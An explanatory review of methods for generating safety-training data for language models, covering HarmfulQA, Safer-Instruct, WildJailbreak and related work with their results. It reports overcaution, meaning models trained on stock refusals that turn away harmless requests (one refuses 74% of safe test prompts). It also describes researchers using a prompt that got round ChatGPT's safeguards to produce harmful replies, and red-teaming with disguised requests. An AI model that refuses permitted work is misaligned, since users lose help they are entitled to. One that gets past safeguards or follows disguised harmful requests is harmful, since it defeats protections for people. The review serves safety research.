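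Some wrong labels are tolerable. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) includes a proof, for a simple classifier, that training on labels from a stronger and a weaker teacher works as long as the stronger teacher is right more often. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that labels based on model size matched the correct answers in 84.5% to 89.1% of agentic pairs, but only about 66% of reasoning pairs. These figures cover only the roughly one-fifth of pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. In one model family, training on the pairs did not improve a stronger model.

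Choosing the preferred response by model size is riskier for safety than RLCD's method, because a larger model without safeguards may write a more competent answer to a harmful request. RLCD's labels at least depend on the quality the developer wants to teach.

### Red-Instruct: generating the questions too

RLCD generated both responses and the label, but people had written its requests. The harmlessness prompts came from just over 40,000 conversations in Anthropic's human dataset. Yang and colleagues thought a model could probably generate such prompts from a much smaller set of examples, but did not test this.

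Bhardwaj and Poria (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*, had ChatGPT generate the questions as well. In the first step of their method, Red-Instruct, they asked it for 10 topics, 10 categories within each topic and 20 harmful questions per category. After ten attempts, two categories, chemistry and political philosophy, still had too few questions. Dropping them left 98 × 20 = 1,960 questions.

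ChatGPT then wrote up to five conversations about each question, in which one speaker tried to get harmful information and the other gave safe, helpful replies. This produced 9,536 safe conversations covering 1,912 questions. Bhardwaj and Poria then used a prompt that bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and had it rewrite the safe replies as harmful ones, which produced 7,356 unsafe conversations covering 1,890 questions. They named the whole collection HarmfulQA, and *IterAlign* (2024) later used its questions to test models.

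About 77% of the safe conversations have an unsafe counterpart, but the share varies by topic, from about 96% for philosophy and ethics to 51% for science and technology and 43% for health and medicine. Formatting errors may explain some of the missing counterparts, but ChatGPT's safeguards were probably also stronger on medical and scientific questions. If so, the data is most limited on some of the subjects where a harmful answer could do the most damage. Training used only the safe conversations that had an unsafe counterpart, so the same subjects were underrepresented among the safe examples too.

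### A loss that could reward unsafe replies

Bhardwaj and Poria trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, in two ways. One version learned only from the safe conversations, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The other began with 200 steps on both safe and unsafe conversations. During those steps, safe replies had the usual fine-tuning loss, while the loss on an unsafe reply depended on its negative log-likelihood, ℓ, which rises as the reply becomes less likely:

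loss = −0.1 × ℓ, if ℓ is 1 or less

loss = ℓ, if ℓ is more than 1

The first line makes a likely unsafe reply less likely. On its own, it would let the model keep lowering its loss without limit by making unsafe replies ever less probable. In practice, the model eventually stopped producing text. The second line prevents this by reversing the direction once ℓ passes 1.

Because of this reversal, the loss trains the model to imitate the unsafe reply when ℓ is above the threshold. This term has ten times the weight of the one that pushes the model away from the reply below the threshold. If ℓ is an average over tokens, as is usual, the threshold corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. The model may well have given many of ChatGPT's harmful replies lower token probabilities than that from the start, in which case it was learning to produce them.

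Other losses avoid the collapse by gradually shrinking their updates. DPO's updates shrink as the gap between the two responses grows. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) uses only unsafe responses, and its updates shrink as those responses become less likely. The weight of each update is 2e^(βR) / (1 + e^(βR)), where R is now the log-ratio of a response's probability to its probability under the reference model. This weight is 1 at the start of training and, with β at 0.1, falls to about 0.09 once R reaches −30.

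The unsafe conversations gave mixed results. The attack success rates in the table come from 200 harmful questions, which the researchers asked both plainly and with two ways around safeguards. The last column comes from a separate multiple-choice test.

| Model | Attack success, plain questions | Attack success, average of all three methods | Picked the more harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 2.5% | 47.7% | 68.9% |
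| Trained on safe replies only | 1.5% | 42.1% | 70.7% |
| Trained on safe and unsafe replies | 5.0% | 49.2% | 81.0% |

Training on safe replies helped slightly. Adding unsafe replies cancelled the reduction in attack success and left the model slightly worse than the original Vicuna. On plain questions the differences were small: Vicuna gave 5 harmful answers out of 200, compared with 3 after training on safe replies and 10 after adding unsafe ones. Bhardwaj and Poria attribute the decline to unstable training, which is plausible, but the reversed loss could also have taught the model some of the harmful replies directly.

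Yet the same model became better at picking the more harmless of two answers. The test had only about 50 questions on harmlessness, so the model's lead over the safe-only model is about five questions. Still, training can improve a model's ability to recognise a safer answer without improving its ability to write one. *ECHO* (2026) reports a more extreme split in recent preference training, in which models kept ranking unseen pairs of answers accurately while their own writing collapsed. Across its runs, higher ranking accuracy tended to go with worse scores from an outside judge.

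## Late 2023: deriving instructions from existing harmful text

RLCD and Red-Instruct both needed a model to write the unsafe response. In late 2023, Shi and colleagues removed that need with Safer-Instruct. They gathered harmful posts that people had written online and trained a model to guess what request each post might be answering. They used the guess as the harmful instruction and the post as the rejected response. Only the chosen response still had to be generated, and safety-trained models write those readily.

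### Earlier work on guessing the instruction

Instruction induction means producing an instruction from a text that could be the response to it. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Instruction Induction* for a slightly different task. They showed a model five pairs of inputs and outputs, such as "Sorry I messed up" and "I apologise for my wrongdoings", and asked what instruction connected them. They tested each proposed instruction by giving it to a model with new inputs and checking the outputs. By this measure, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, did about two-thirds as well as people, and the original GPT-3 did about a tenth as well.

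Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to ordinary documents in *LongForm*. They took 15,000 passages from the web and Wikipedia and asked a GPT-3 model what instruction each one could answer. For a post about dipping pizza rolls in ranch dressing, the model wrote "Describe your favorite snack food."

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, fine-tuned LLaMA specifically to predict an instruction from its response, using 3,200 human-written examples. They then had it write instructions for about 502,000 web passages. Another version of LLaMA scored the resulting pairs out of five, and only 41,821 (8%) reached the top band. Training on the unfiltered pairs didn't improve the model, however many were used, but training on the top-scoring pairs did. The name comes from backtranslation in machine translation, which pairs human-written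 sentences in the target language with machine-written source sentences.

Both projects use human text as the output because that is what the model learns to write, and this confines the machine's mistakes to the instruction. Safer-Instruct also uses human text as the output, but its model learns to avoid that text, so good writing is no advantage. It uses human text because harmful text already exists and can be collected without a safeguard blocking it.

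### From a post to a preference pair

If the advice about the flatmate's diary were a post on a forum, the method would work roughly like this:

1. Ordinary instruction tuning trains a model to maximise P(y | x), the probability of response y given instruction x. Shi and colleagues reversed the order and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to maximise P(x | y). They used ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share.
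2. The reversed model receives the post, "Wait until she goes out, and put it back exactly as you found it." It might return "How do I read my flatmate's diary without her finding out?"
3. GPT-4 answers yes or no to the question of whether this instruction is safe to answer. The researchers keep it only if GPT-4 says no.
4. GPT-4 writes a reply to the instruction, which becomes the chosen response. It then checks its own reply against 14 categories of harm, and the researchers drop the pair if the reply fails. A second version of the dataset uses the sentence "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" as every chosen response.

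Shi and colleagues describe the aim of step 2 as finding the prompt that makes the post most likely. That would be the x with the highest P(y | x), which is not quite what the reversed model learns. By Bayes' rule,

P(x | y) = P(y | x) P(x) / P(y)

so the model also takes into account how common an instruction is, P(x).

This difference helps because the prompt most likely to produce the diary advice is probably "Repeat this sentence" followed by the advice, which is useless as a harmful instruction. Suppose that prompt produces the advice with probability 0.9 but has a P(x) of only 10^−15, while the diary question produces that exact wording with probability 10^−6 and has a P(x) of 10^−7. The products are 0.9 × 10^−15 for the repeat prompt and 10^−13 for the diary question, so the model favours the diary question by about 110 to 1. However, unusual kinds of request also have a low P(x),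 and the researchers acknowledge that their instructions may lean towards whatever was common in ShareGPT.

A single post can also fit several instructions. The diary advice would be an equally good answer to someone who wants to borrow a girlfriend's ring and have it measured before proposing. Honovich and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in their task and found that five examples usually resolved it, but Safer-Instruct derives each instruction from only one post.

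GPT-4's filter should remove the ring question, since it is harmless. But the filter assesses only the instruction, not whether the post answers it, so Safer-Instruct can keep an unsafe request paired with an unrelated post. That pair still favours the refusal, but its rejected response doesn't show the model what compliance would look like. Li and colleagues scored the instruction and response together, which would catch such a mismatch.

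### What the filters kept

The posts covered four categories taken from OpenAI's moderation policies. The table gives counts after both of GPT-4's checks, so it doesn't show how many pairs each check removed.

| Category | Source of the posts | Candidates | Pairs kept | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | A research collection of online comments | 5,004 | 3,274 | 65% |
| Illegal activities | Two Reddit forums for illegal and unethical tips | 4,198 | 2,384 | 57% |
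| Sexual content | A Reddit forum for erotic stories | 4,411 | 2,149 | 49% |
| Self-harm | Two Reddit forums on suicide and depression, and Twitter | 8,604 | 2,447 | 28% |
| Total | | 22,217 | 10,254 | 46% |

Self-harm made up 39% of the candidates but just over half of the discards. One likely reason is that many of these posts came from people in distress. An instruction derived from such a post may be a request for comfort or an invitation to describe a bad week, and a model should answer both.

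Some of the self-harm pairs that survived are probably poor training data too. The category includes posts whose writers say they are hurting themselves or intend to, which an assistant would hardly ever write. The matching instruction may also read like a message from someone who needs help, and a bare "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" is a bad reply to that person. Shi and colleagues recognised this problem and noted that GPT-4 itself often gave only a stock refusal. *PsychoSafe* (2026) proposes a fuller reply with a supportive refusal, a brief self-help step, a referral to outside help and a supportive closing.

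The dataset also relied on more human work than the word "automated" in the paper's title implies. People wrote every rejected response, and 7,912 annotators had already labelled the collection that supplied the hate speech. The researchers chose the forums, whose members had in effect sorted posts by topic. The word "semi-automatically", used in an abstract on the first author's website, seems to describe the method better. Reusing posts is also risky because they may contain personal data and anyone could swap the labels to train a harmful model.

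### The quality check

One of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen pairs and judged 97% of the instructions valid, 99% of the chosen responses appropriate and 100% of the rejected responses inappropriate. All three parts passed in 96% of pairs. Allowing only for sampling error, the true figure would be between about 92% and 98%.

The bigger uncertainty is that only one person did the rating, and had also helped build the dataset. People often disagree about harm. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), more than 70 crowdworkers labeled answers from an early chat model. They agreed 81.7% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.9% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful.

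The perfect score for rejected responses also doesn't show how often the reversed model guessed a request that the post answers. The check measured whether the response was inappropriate for the instruction, and an irrelevant post would count as inappropriate too.

### Training Alpaca on the pairs

Shi and colleagues tested the data on Alpaca, a version of the 7B LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Training on safety pairs alone would have made it refuse too much, so they used 9,000 pairs, half about safety and half about helpfulness. The helpfulness half took ordinary instructions and good answers from Alpaca's training data. They drew its rejected responses at random from the safety half's chosen responses, so most were refusals unrelated to the question. They trained the model with SFT and then DPO (β = 0.1).

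For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of Alpaca in the same way on 9,000 pairs from HH, Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They also tested Beaver, an Alpaca model that a Peking University team had trained on BeaverTails labels using the team's own reinforcement learning method.

The test had 900 prompts, with 300 each from HH, BeaverTails and held-out Safer-Instruct data. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged safe. Its last column leaves out the Safer-Instruct prompts.

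| Model | HH | BeaverTails | Safer-Instruct | All three | First two only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 48.0 | 53.0 | 17.7 | 39.6 | 50.5 |
| Beaver | 96.3 | 87.7 | 25.7 | 69.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca trained on HH | 86.0 | 81.7 | 47.7 | 71.8 | 83.9 |
| Alpaca trained on Safer-Instruct, GPT-4 replies | 94.7 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 85.9 | 92.4 |
| Alpaca trained on Safer-Instruct, fixed refusal | 94.7 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 94.2 |
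| GPT-4 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 59.7 | 86.3 | 99.7 |

### Did it beat human labels?

Shi and colleagues say in their abstract that the model outperforms models trained on human-annotated safety data. On the full test, it outperforms the HH model by 14 points and Beaver by 16, even with GPT-4's replies as the chosen responses.

But the lead over Beaver comes almost entirely from the Safer-Instruct prompts. The same reversed model generated both these prompts and the training instructions from the same kinds of post, so only the Safer-Instruct models had been trained on anything like them. On the other 600 prompts, the model trained on GPT-4's replies gave about two more safe answers than Beaver. With Claude 3 as a second judge, Beaver was slightly ahead on those prompts, at 89.2% to 88.9%. The fixed-refusal model still led Beaver by 2.2 points with GPT-4 as judge, which is small enough to be chance,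 and by 3.9 points with Claude 3.

Leaving out the Safer-Instruct prompts arguably biases the test toward the two rivals instead, because the remaining prompts come from HH and BeaverTails, which supplied the rivals' training data. BeaverTails had taken its own training prompts from Anthropic's red-team data. Matching Beaver on these prompts with 4,500 safety pairs is a good result. It supports the claim that the method can equal human labels, but not that it beats them.

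The comparison with Beaver is also hard to interpret because Beaver's training method differed as well as its data. The version tested was also the first of three, and more human work would probably have produced a stronger rival. According to *Safe RLHF* (2023), which describes Beaver's training, crowdworkers labelled 53.1% of Alpaca's answers harmful on the project's own test prompts, but only 2.5% of the third version's. Later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to find remaining weaknesses.

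The comparison with HH is cleaner, because the starting model, the training procedure and the number of pairs were the same. The Safer-Instruct model with GPT-4's replies stays well ahead when its own prompts are excluded, by 8.5 points with GPT-4 as the judge and 10.8 with Claude 3. It even wins on the HH prompts. This is a real advantage over HH, but HH is a weak example of human labelling, because the preferred answers that Chehbouni and colleagues read were poor.

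The two training stages give some idea of where the advantage came from. The table again omits the Safer-Instruct prompts and uses GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training data | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 82.9% | 83.9% |
| Safer-Instruct, GPT-4 replies | 77.2% | 92.4% |

After SFT alone, the model trained on Safer-Instruct was less safe than the one trained on HH. DPO then raised its score by 15 points, but raised the HH model's score by only one. Shi and colleagues suggest that the two responses in an HH pair probably came from the same model and were too similar for the model to learn much from them, whereas the forum post and GPT-4 reply in a Safer-Instruct pair are very different.

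This is some of the better evidence so far that rejected responses can be useful, but it doesn't show that they have to be harmful. DPO was also the first stage at which the model saw refusals marked as the wrong answer to ordinary questions. That may have taught it to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones, regardless of what the posts contained. The researchers didn't try the obvious control of replacing each post with harmless but irrelevant text to see whether the gain remained. The posts were also off-policy, and Alpaca would rarely have written anything like them.

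### One model in four roles

GPT-4 filtered the instructions, wrote the chosen responses, and used the same prompt to check those responses and to grade the finished models. A model trained on responses that GPT-4 had approved could therefore score well simply by matching GPT-4's safety judgments.

The second judge's scores mostly resolve this concern. Claude 3 was stricter with every model, but it still rated the two Safer-Instruct models much higher on the full test, at 81.6% and 93.7%, compared with 67.1% for Beaver and 65.9% for the HH model. However, a second judge can't correct for the choice of test prompts, a third of which GPT-4 had filtered.

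Shi and colleagues took the grading prompt from Ji and colleagues and cite human agreement of more than 95% for it. They then found that GPT-4 wrongly flagged many answers when the user's instruction contained hate speech. Asking GPT-4 to explain before giving its verdict seemed to help, but they don't give an error rate for the revised prompt. Nearly a third of the dataset came from hate speech, so any remaining errors of this kind would mostly affect scores on the Safer-Instruct prompts.

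### Why the fixed refusal did so well

Replacing all of GPT-4's replies with one sentence raised the average from 85.9% to 95.0%. Most of the gain was on the Safer-Instruct prompts, where the score rose from 73.0% to 96.7%. The score on HH prompts did not change. Shi and colleagues offer two explanations. Some of GPT-4's replies may have been harmful despite the check. Others may have given safe partial answers to bad requests, which could teach a small model that answering such requests is acceptable.

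The structure of the training data suggests another explanation. In this version, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" is the chosen response in the safety half. The helpfulness half uses the safety half's chosen responses as its rejected ones, so the same sentence is the rejected response there. DPO raises the sentence's probability for one set of instructions and lowers it for the other, so the model only has to learn whether to output it. GPT-4's replies take many forms and average 82 tokens, so they are harder to learn from 4,500 examples.

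A judge's bias toward apologetic text might have raised the score. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 model judges to compare two copies of the same text, one of which began with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 points out of 100, and two smaller Claude 3 models did so by 46 and 67. The bias probably matters little here, because the Safer-Instruct judges rated one answer at a time and a bare refusal is safe. It could have raised the scores of answers that began with an apology and then complied.

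The simplest explanation may be that the test only rewards caution. A model that gave the same refusal to every message would score 100%. The result therefore means little without a measure of over-refusal.

### Was over-refusal measured?

Shi and colleagues didn't directly test whether the fixed-refusal model also refused ordinary questions. They used MT-Bench, a set of demanding open-ended questions on which GPT-4 grades a model's answers out of ten. The fixed-refusal model scored 4.63 and the model trained on GPT-4's replies scored 4.78, compared with 4.43 for Alpaca and 3.03 for the HH model. A model that refused most ordinary questions could not have scored that well. They also ran three tests of knowledge and reasoning, but these usually compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so a tendency to refuse would hardly show up.

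None of these tests includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Linux process, and the training data did little to teach the model to handle them. The harmful instructions in that data came from hate speech, erotica and forum posts, while the harmless ones were everyday tasks, so a model could tell them apart by vocabulary alone.

Later evidence suggests that a fixed refusal encourages exactly this shortcut. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and changed only the wording of the safe responses. They then measured how often the model answered the harmless questions in XSTest, the over-refusal test mentioned earlier:

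| Safe responses in training | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|
| A refusal followed by a reason | 39% |
| A refusal only | 48% |
| One of 15 refusals followed by a reason | 55% |
| A reason only | 71% |

All four models complied with only 2 to 6% of plainly harmful requests, and the reason-only model reached 6% on one of the two tests. Refusing so many harmless questions therefore added very little safety. The repetition itself seems to cause some of these refusals. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing.

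In another experiment, they added a refusal only to training examples that contained a particular word, such as "shoot". The model then answered harmless questions containing that word less often, while its behaviour on most other risky words hardly changed.

These models had only SFT, so the figures don't transfer directly. Safer-Instruct also marked refusals as wrong for half its prompts, which should have limited the damage. Even so, the fixed-refusal model probably refused many harmless questions that sounded dangerous, and its 95.0% doesn't mean a stock sentence is better training data than a considered reply.

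### GPT-4's score on the new prompts

GPT-4 gave safe answers to almost every HH and BeaverTails prompt but to only 59.7% of Safer-Instruct prompts, or 49.8% when Claude 3 judged the answers. Shi and colleagues found this surprising because GPT-4 answered many instructions that it had already flagged as unsafe to answer. They suggest that instruction induction could be used for automatic red teaming.

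That seems right in principle, because recognising a bad request when asked about it is a different task from declining it in conversation. Prompts derived from real posts may also have been less familiar to GPT-4 than the published red-team prompts.

The exact rate is harder to trust. Some of the failures could be false alarms caused by hate speech in the instruction. Also, a pair entered the dataset only if GPT-4 had written a reply to its instruction that passed the same safety check. If the held-out prompts went through that step too, GPT-4 had already answered all of them acceptably, yet it failed about 40% of them on a second attempt. That would mean either its replies or its verdicts varied a great deal. If the verdicts did, the other models' scores on these prompts are also unreliable.

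### Working from examples and working from rules

Shi and colleagues contrast their approach with methods that start from rules, such as the principles in Constitutional AI or a short list of seed instructions. They argue that such methods cover only what their designers thought of and carry over the designers' biases. Starting from examples lets the data determine what harmful requests look like.

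The argument is convincing for variety within a category. A model asked to list harmful questions, as in Red-Instruct, tends to give the obvious ones, while thousands of posts by different people contain situations and phrasings that nobody would think to list.

People still had to choose the dataset's categories. The list, which covered hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and illegal activities, came from a company's policy. GPT-4 then applied its own unstated rules about what is safe to answer. The researchers acknowledge that the definition of "unsafe" is subjective and that their filter may miss some problems.

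Public posts are also a biased sample of harm. People write forum posts for other readers, and they may ask a chatbot for different things in private. Moderators had removed most of the illegal content on Reddit before the researchers collected the posts, so the worst examples were missing. A method that depends on existing text will also produce few examples of harms that people rarely describe in public.

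Later work has used harmful text without keeping it as the rejected response. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took web pages that a classifier had rated as seriously harmful and had a model turn each one into a dialogue. A user makes a related request, and the assistant declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The harmful page supplies only the subject, so the requests reflect the variety of real text and the page doesn't need to fit as an answer.

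They added these dialogues to the pretraining data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, along with filtered and rewritten web text and tags marking unsafe passages. Together, these changes cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4% and modestly increased over-refusal. It is unclear how much of the reduction came from the dialogues, but the approach at least shows that harmful text can be a useful source of instructions even when nobody trains a model against the text itself.

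## 2024 to 2026: widening coverage and adding harmless look-alikes

Safer-Instruct could cover only the harms that people had written about in public. The alternative was to list harms and have a model write requests for each. Shi and colleagues had criticised this approach for missing harms that the list's designers didn't think of. From 2024, researchers tried to address this criticism with longer, branching lists and checks for gaps. They also generated harmless prompts that look dangerous, because training on more kinds of harm can teach a model to refuse harmless requests.

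### From a list of harms to a set of requests

The basic loop comes from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which generated ordinary instructions. The researchers started with a pool of 175 tasks they had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two generated, and had it write new ones. A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The loop produced 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 54% also had a valid input and output.

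This filter catches near-copies but misses paraphrases. Changing "flatmate's" to "sister's" in "How do I read my flatmate's diary without her finding out?" leaves ten of the eleven words in place. The similarity is about 0.9, so the filter would drop the new version. "What is the safest way to look through a roommate's private journal?" shares almost no words with the original and would count as new.

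Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, added topics to the generation process. They wrote 20 types of question, had a model propose topics for them, removed duplicate topics and then asked for instructions that combined a type with a topic. Fixing the topic in advance makes it harder for the model to keep repeating the same few. They called this red teaming, but most of the types they list are questions that a model can't answer reliably, such as ones about future events.

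*Aligners* (Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reused the procedure and generated the responses too. For each question, the base model Falcon 40B wrote a poor response, a critique and a better response, producing just over 100,000 triples each for ethics, factuality and helpfulness. This is much like Constitutional AI's draft, critique and revision, except that the draft is kept. One example question, which asks what to do after seeing an interview panel discriminate against a candidate, isn't really a harmful instruction.

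Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE-RT*, applied the same branching idea to harm itself. For the diary request, it would work roughly like this:

1. The pipeline starts from a taxonomy of harms with broad categories, such as privacy.
2. It divides each category until it reaches narrow "leaf" categories, such as snooping at home.
3. A model writes a passage of text about the leaf category, perhaps a story about a curious flatmate.
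4. A model turns the passage into requests, one of which might be the diary question.
5. A model without safeguards supplies the rejected response, and a safety-trained model supplies the chosen one.

The passage in step 3 probably adds detail that a category name alone lacks. The result was 51,000 prompts with responses, on about 1,500 topics.

Kumar and colleagues also used the prompts to attack existing models, but they counted successes by category, not by prompt. This can make a weak attack look strong. If a category contains 100 prompts, each with an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. A follow-up, *Efficacy of the SAGE-RT Dataset for Model Safety Alignment*, reports that training on this data gave better safety results than training on HH, with a fraction of the examples, though HH is a weak baseline.

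### Asking what is missing

A fixed taxonomy still depends on the people who draw it up. *Data Advisor* (2024) instead extends the list during generation, by repeating three steps:

1. A model adds the type of harm in the newest prompts to a running summary.
2. It reads the summary and names a category that is missing.
3. It writes new prompts for that category, with a few earlier prompts as examples.

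The summary might list self-harm, violence and illegal activities. If the model then proposed adding invasion of privacy, the next batch could include the diary request.

In the experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote 10,000 prompts this way and Llama 2-Chat wrote safe responses to them. The researchers fine-tuned three base models on this data plus 9,000 ordinary examples. For comparison, they did the same with 10,000 prompts from a Self-Instruct loop. On CatQA, a test of 550 harmful questions, the base models gave safe answers 26% to 47% of the time. The Self-Instruct data raised the rate of safe answers by an average of 41.5 points, and the Data Advisor data raised it by 51.6. On BeaverTails questions, the gains were 26.7 and 31.3 points.

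Looking for gaps seems to help, even though the steps are fairly error-prone. The model updated its summary correctly 84% of the time, and 75% of the categories it proposed were new. But the check for newness compared key words, so an old harm with a new name could count as new.

The model also had instructions to be creative and to avoid words already on the list, and some of its later categories are far-fetched. The example for one, "Conceptual Discombobulation", is a request for ways to challenge the foundations of a philosophical belief and so confuse the person who holds it. Apart from the stated wish to cause discomfort, the request resembles much ordinary philosophy teaching. A dataset that treats such requests as harmful may teach models to refuse harmless ones. The researchers measured usefulness only with a multiple-choice knowledge test, which would not detect such refusals.

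### Why harmless look-alikes are needed

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. A few hundred safety examples made the models much safer, but larger numbers made them refuse harmless questions such as "How can I kill weeds?"

The word "kill" probably triggered these refusals, as "shoot" did in Kim and Kim's experiment. A harmless look-alike breaks the link between such a word and refusal. In the diary example, the look-alike could be "How do I stop my flatmate reading my diary?", which shares most of the vocabulary but deserves a helpful answer.

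XSTest contains 250 safe prompts of this kind, and only these count towards the over-refusal rate. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A classifier or another model usually labels which responses are refusals.

### WildJailbreak's four types of example

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes harmless look-alikes of both direct harmful requests and harmful requests that disguise their purpose.

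| Type of prompt | Examples | Response in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, harmful | 50,050 | Refusal |
| Direct, harmless | 50,050 | Helpful answer |
| Disguised, harmful | 82,728 | Refusal |
| Disguised, harmless | 78,706 | Helpful answer |

GPT-4 wrote the direct prompts. The harmful ones cover 13 risk categories, and the harmless ones imitate XSTest's categories. Models then rewrote both kinds using disguises that the researchers had collected from real chat logs. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, and the researchers paired each disguised harmful prompt with the refusal to its direct version. The dataset has only one response per prompt, so it is for SFT rather than preference training.

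The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on 300,000 ordinary examples and 50,000 examples of each type from WildJailbreak. They also trained versions that left out some of the types. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

| Safety data used | Answered direct harmful | Answered disguised harmful | Refused direct harmless | Refused disguised harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
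| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Direct only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Direct harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

Training on direct examples gave little protection against disguised requests, and a model trained only on disguised examples still answered a fifth of direct harmful requests. Adding harmless look-alikes of disguised requests reduced over-refusal the most. Without them, the model learned to refuse anything that looked disguised, including more than half of the harmless prompts.

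The case for the direct look-alikes is much weaker. Adding them to the direct harmful examples cut refusals on XSTest from 10.4% to 6.4%, a difference of ten prompts, but the model with no safety data refused only 8.4%. The 300,000 ordinary examples may have kept over-refusal low on their own, so the researchers' claim that all four types are indispensable seems too strong. The disguised test prompts also came from the same pipeline as the training data, so the results in those two columns may be better than they would be on prompts disguised by other people.

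Quantity mattered more than Bianchi and colleagues' results suggest. 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made a clear difference, but the model needed up to 60,000, alongside 150,000 ordinary examples, to respond properly to more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts.

Another baseline was trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses from existing human-labelled data, including HH. It answered 66.0% of direct harmful requests, worse than the 59.1% for the model trained with no safety data. *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests that those responses were not good enough to imitate, which fits Chehbouni and colleagues' reading of HH.

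### Pairs from a written specification

General lists of harms leave out the rules that a particular developer wants its model to follow. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecAlign*, generated preference pairs directly from such rules, which they took from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Their method works as follows:

1. A program samples between 8 and 13 rules to form a small specification. A fixed order of priority settles conflicts between them.
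2. A planner model designs a test of the rules, an attacker model writes the request and a defender model answers it.
3. A judge model decides whether the answer breaks a rule. If it doesn't, the attacker tries again, up to a total of five attempts.
4. An answer that breaks a rule becomes the rejected response. The model that will be trained then answers the same request with the rules in its prompt, and this becomes the chosen response.

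The chosen response is therefore on-policy, apart from the added rules, while the rejected one comes from another model. The published procedure has no step to check whether the chosen response follows the rules.

To avoid the collapse of diversity seen in 2022, the researchers had the attacker and defender swap roles after each success, and added a new success to the pool only if it differed enough from those already there. Getting unsafe text from well-trained models was again difficult. GPT-5.2 broke the rules too rarely to be a productive defender, so the researchers used models from the less robust GLM family.

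The researchers built ten specifications, each with 277 to 720 pairs, and trained three models separately on each. Average compliance with the rules rose from 73% to 80% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 89% to 93% for Qwen3-8B and from 83% to 92% for GPT-oss-20B. Every model improved on every specification, by about 2 to 23 percentage points. At an average of $0.0382 per example, all 5,700 pairs would have cost about $218, so it is practical to regenerate the data whenever the rules change.

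The compliance tests came from the same specifications as the training data, although different models wrote the tests. Results on outside tests are less certain because most of the scores are multiples of 1/59, which suggests samples of only 59 prompts. With samples that small, one answer would change a score by 1.7 points. On one test of unsafe answers, Llama's improvement ranged from 0 to 17 points, depending on the specification.

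### Prompts that disappear during generation

A pipeline can start with good coverage and lose it before training begins. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in a dataset about political persuasion. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for propaganda and manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics.

Their pipeline expands politics into subtopics, each subtopic into specific aims, and each aim into requests from different kinds of user, drawn from a list of 38. It also controls the length of the requests and rejects near-duplicates. Qwen3-8B, instructed to refuse, then writes the refusals it will later be trained on. The WildGuard classifier checks that each response is a refusal.

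A standard pipeline discards any prompt whose response fails this check, which here would have removed 8,009 of 40,293 prompts (19.88%). The loss is unlikely to be random, since a model that answers a request despite being told to refuse probably needs training on that request more than on most others. A similar loss may explain HarmfulQA's uneven coverage of medicine and science.

López-Ávila and colleagues tried two repairs. In one, they retried the failed prompts with progressively stronger instructions to refuse, which left 79 failures (0.20%). In the other, they attached a general refusal taken from another prompt.

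Training on the retried data raised refusals of harmful political prompts from 9.47% to 84.75%. On three general safety tests, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%, an increase that the safety scores alone don't show.

The results also don't show that filling the gaps improved the model. The researchers don't rank the repaired datasets above the unrepaired one. Some of the missing prompts may not have deserved a refusal, and training on refusals to those would teach the model to refuse requests it should answer.

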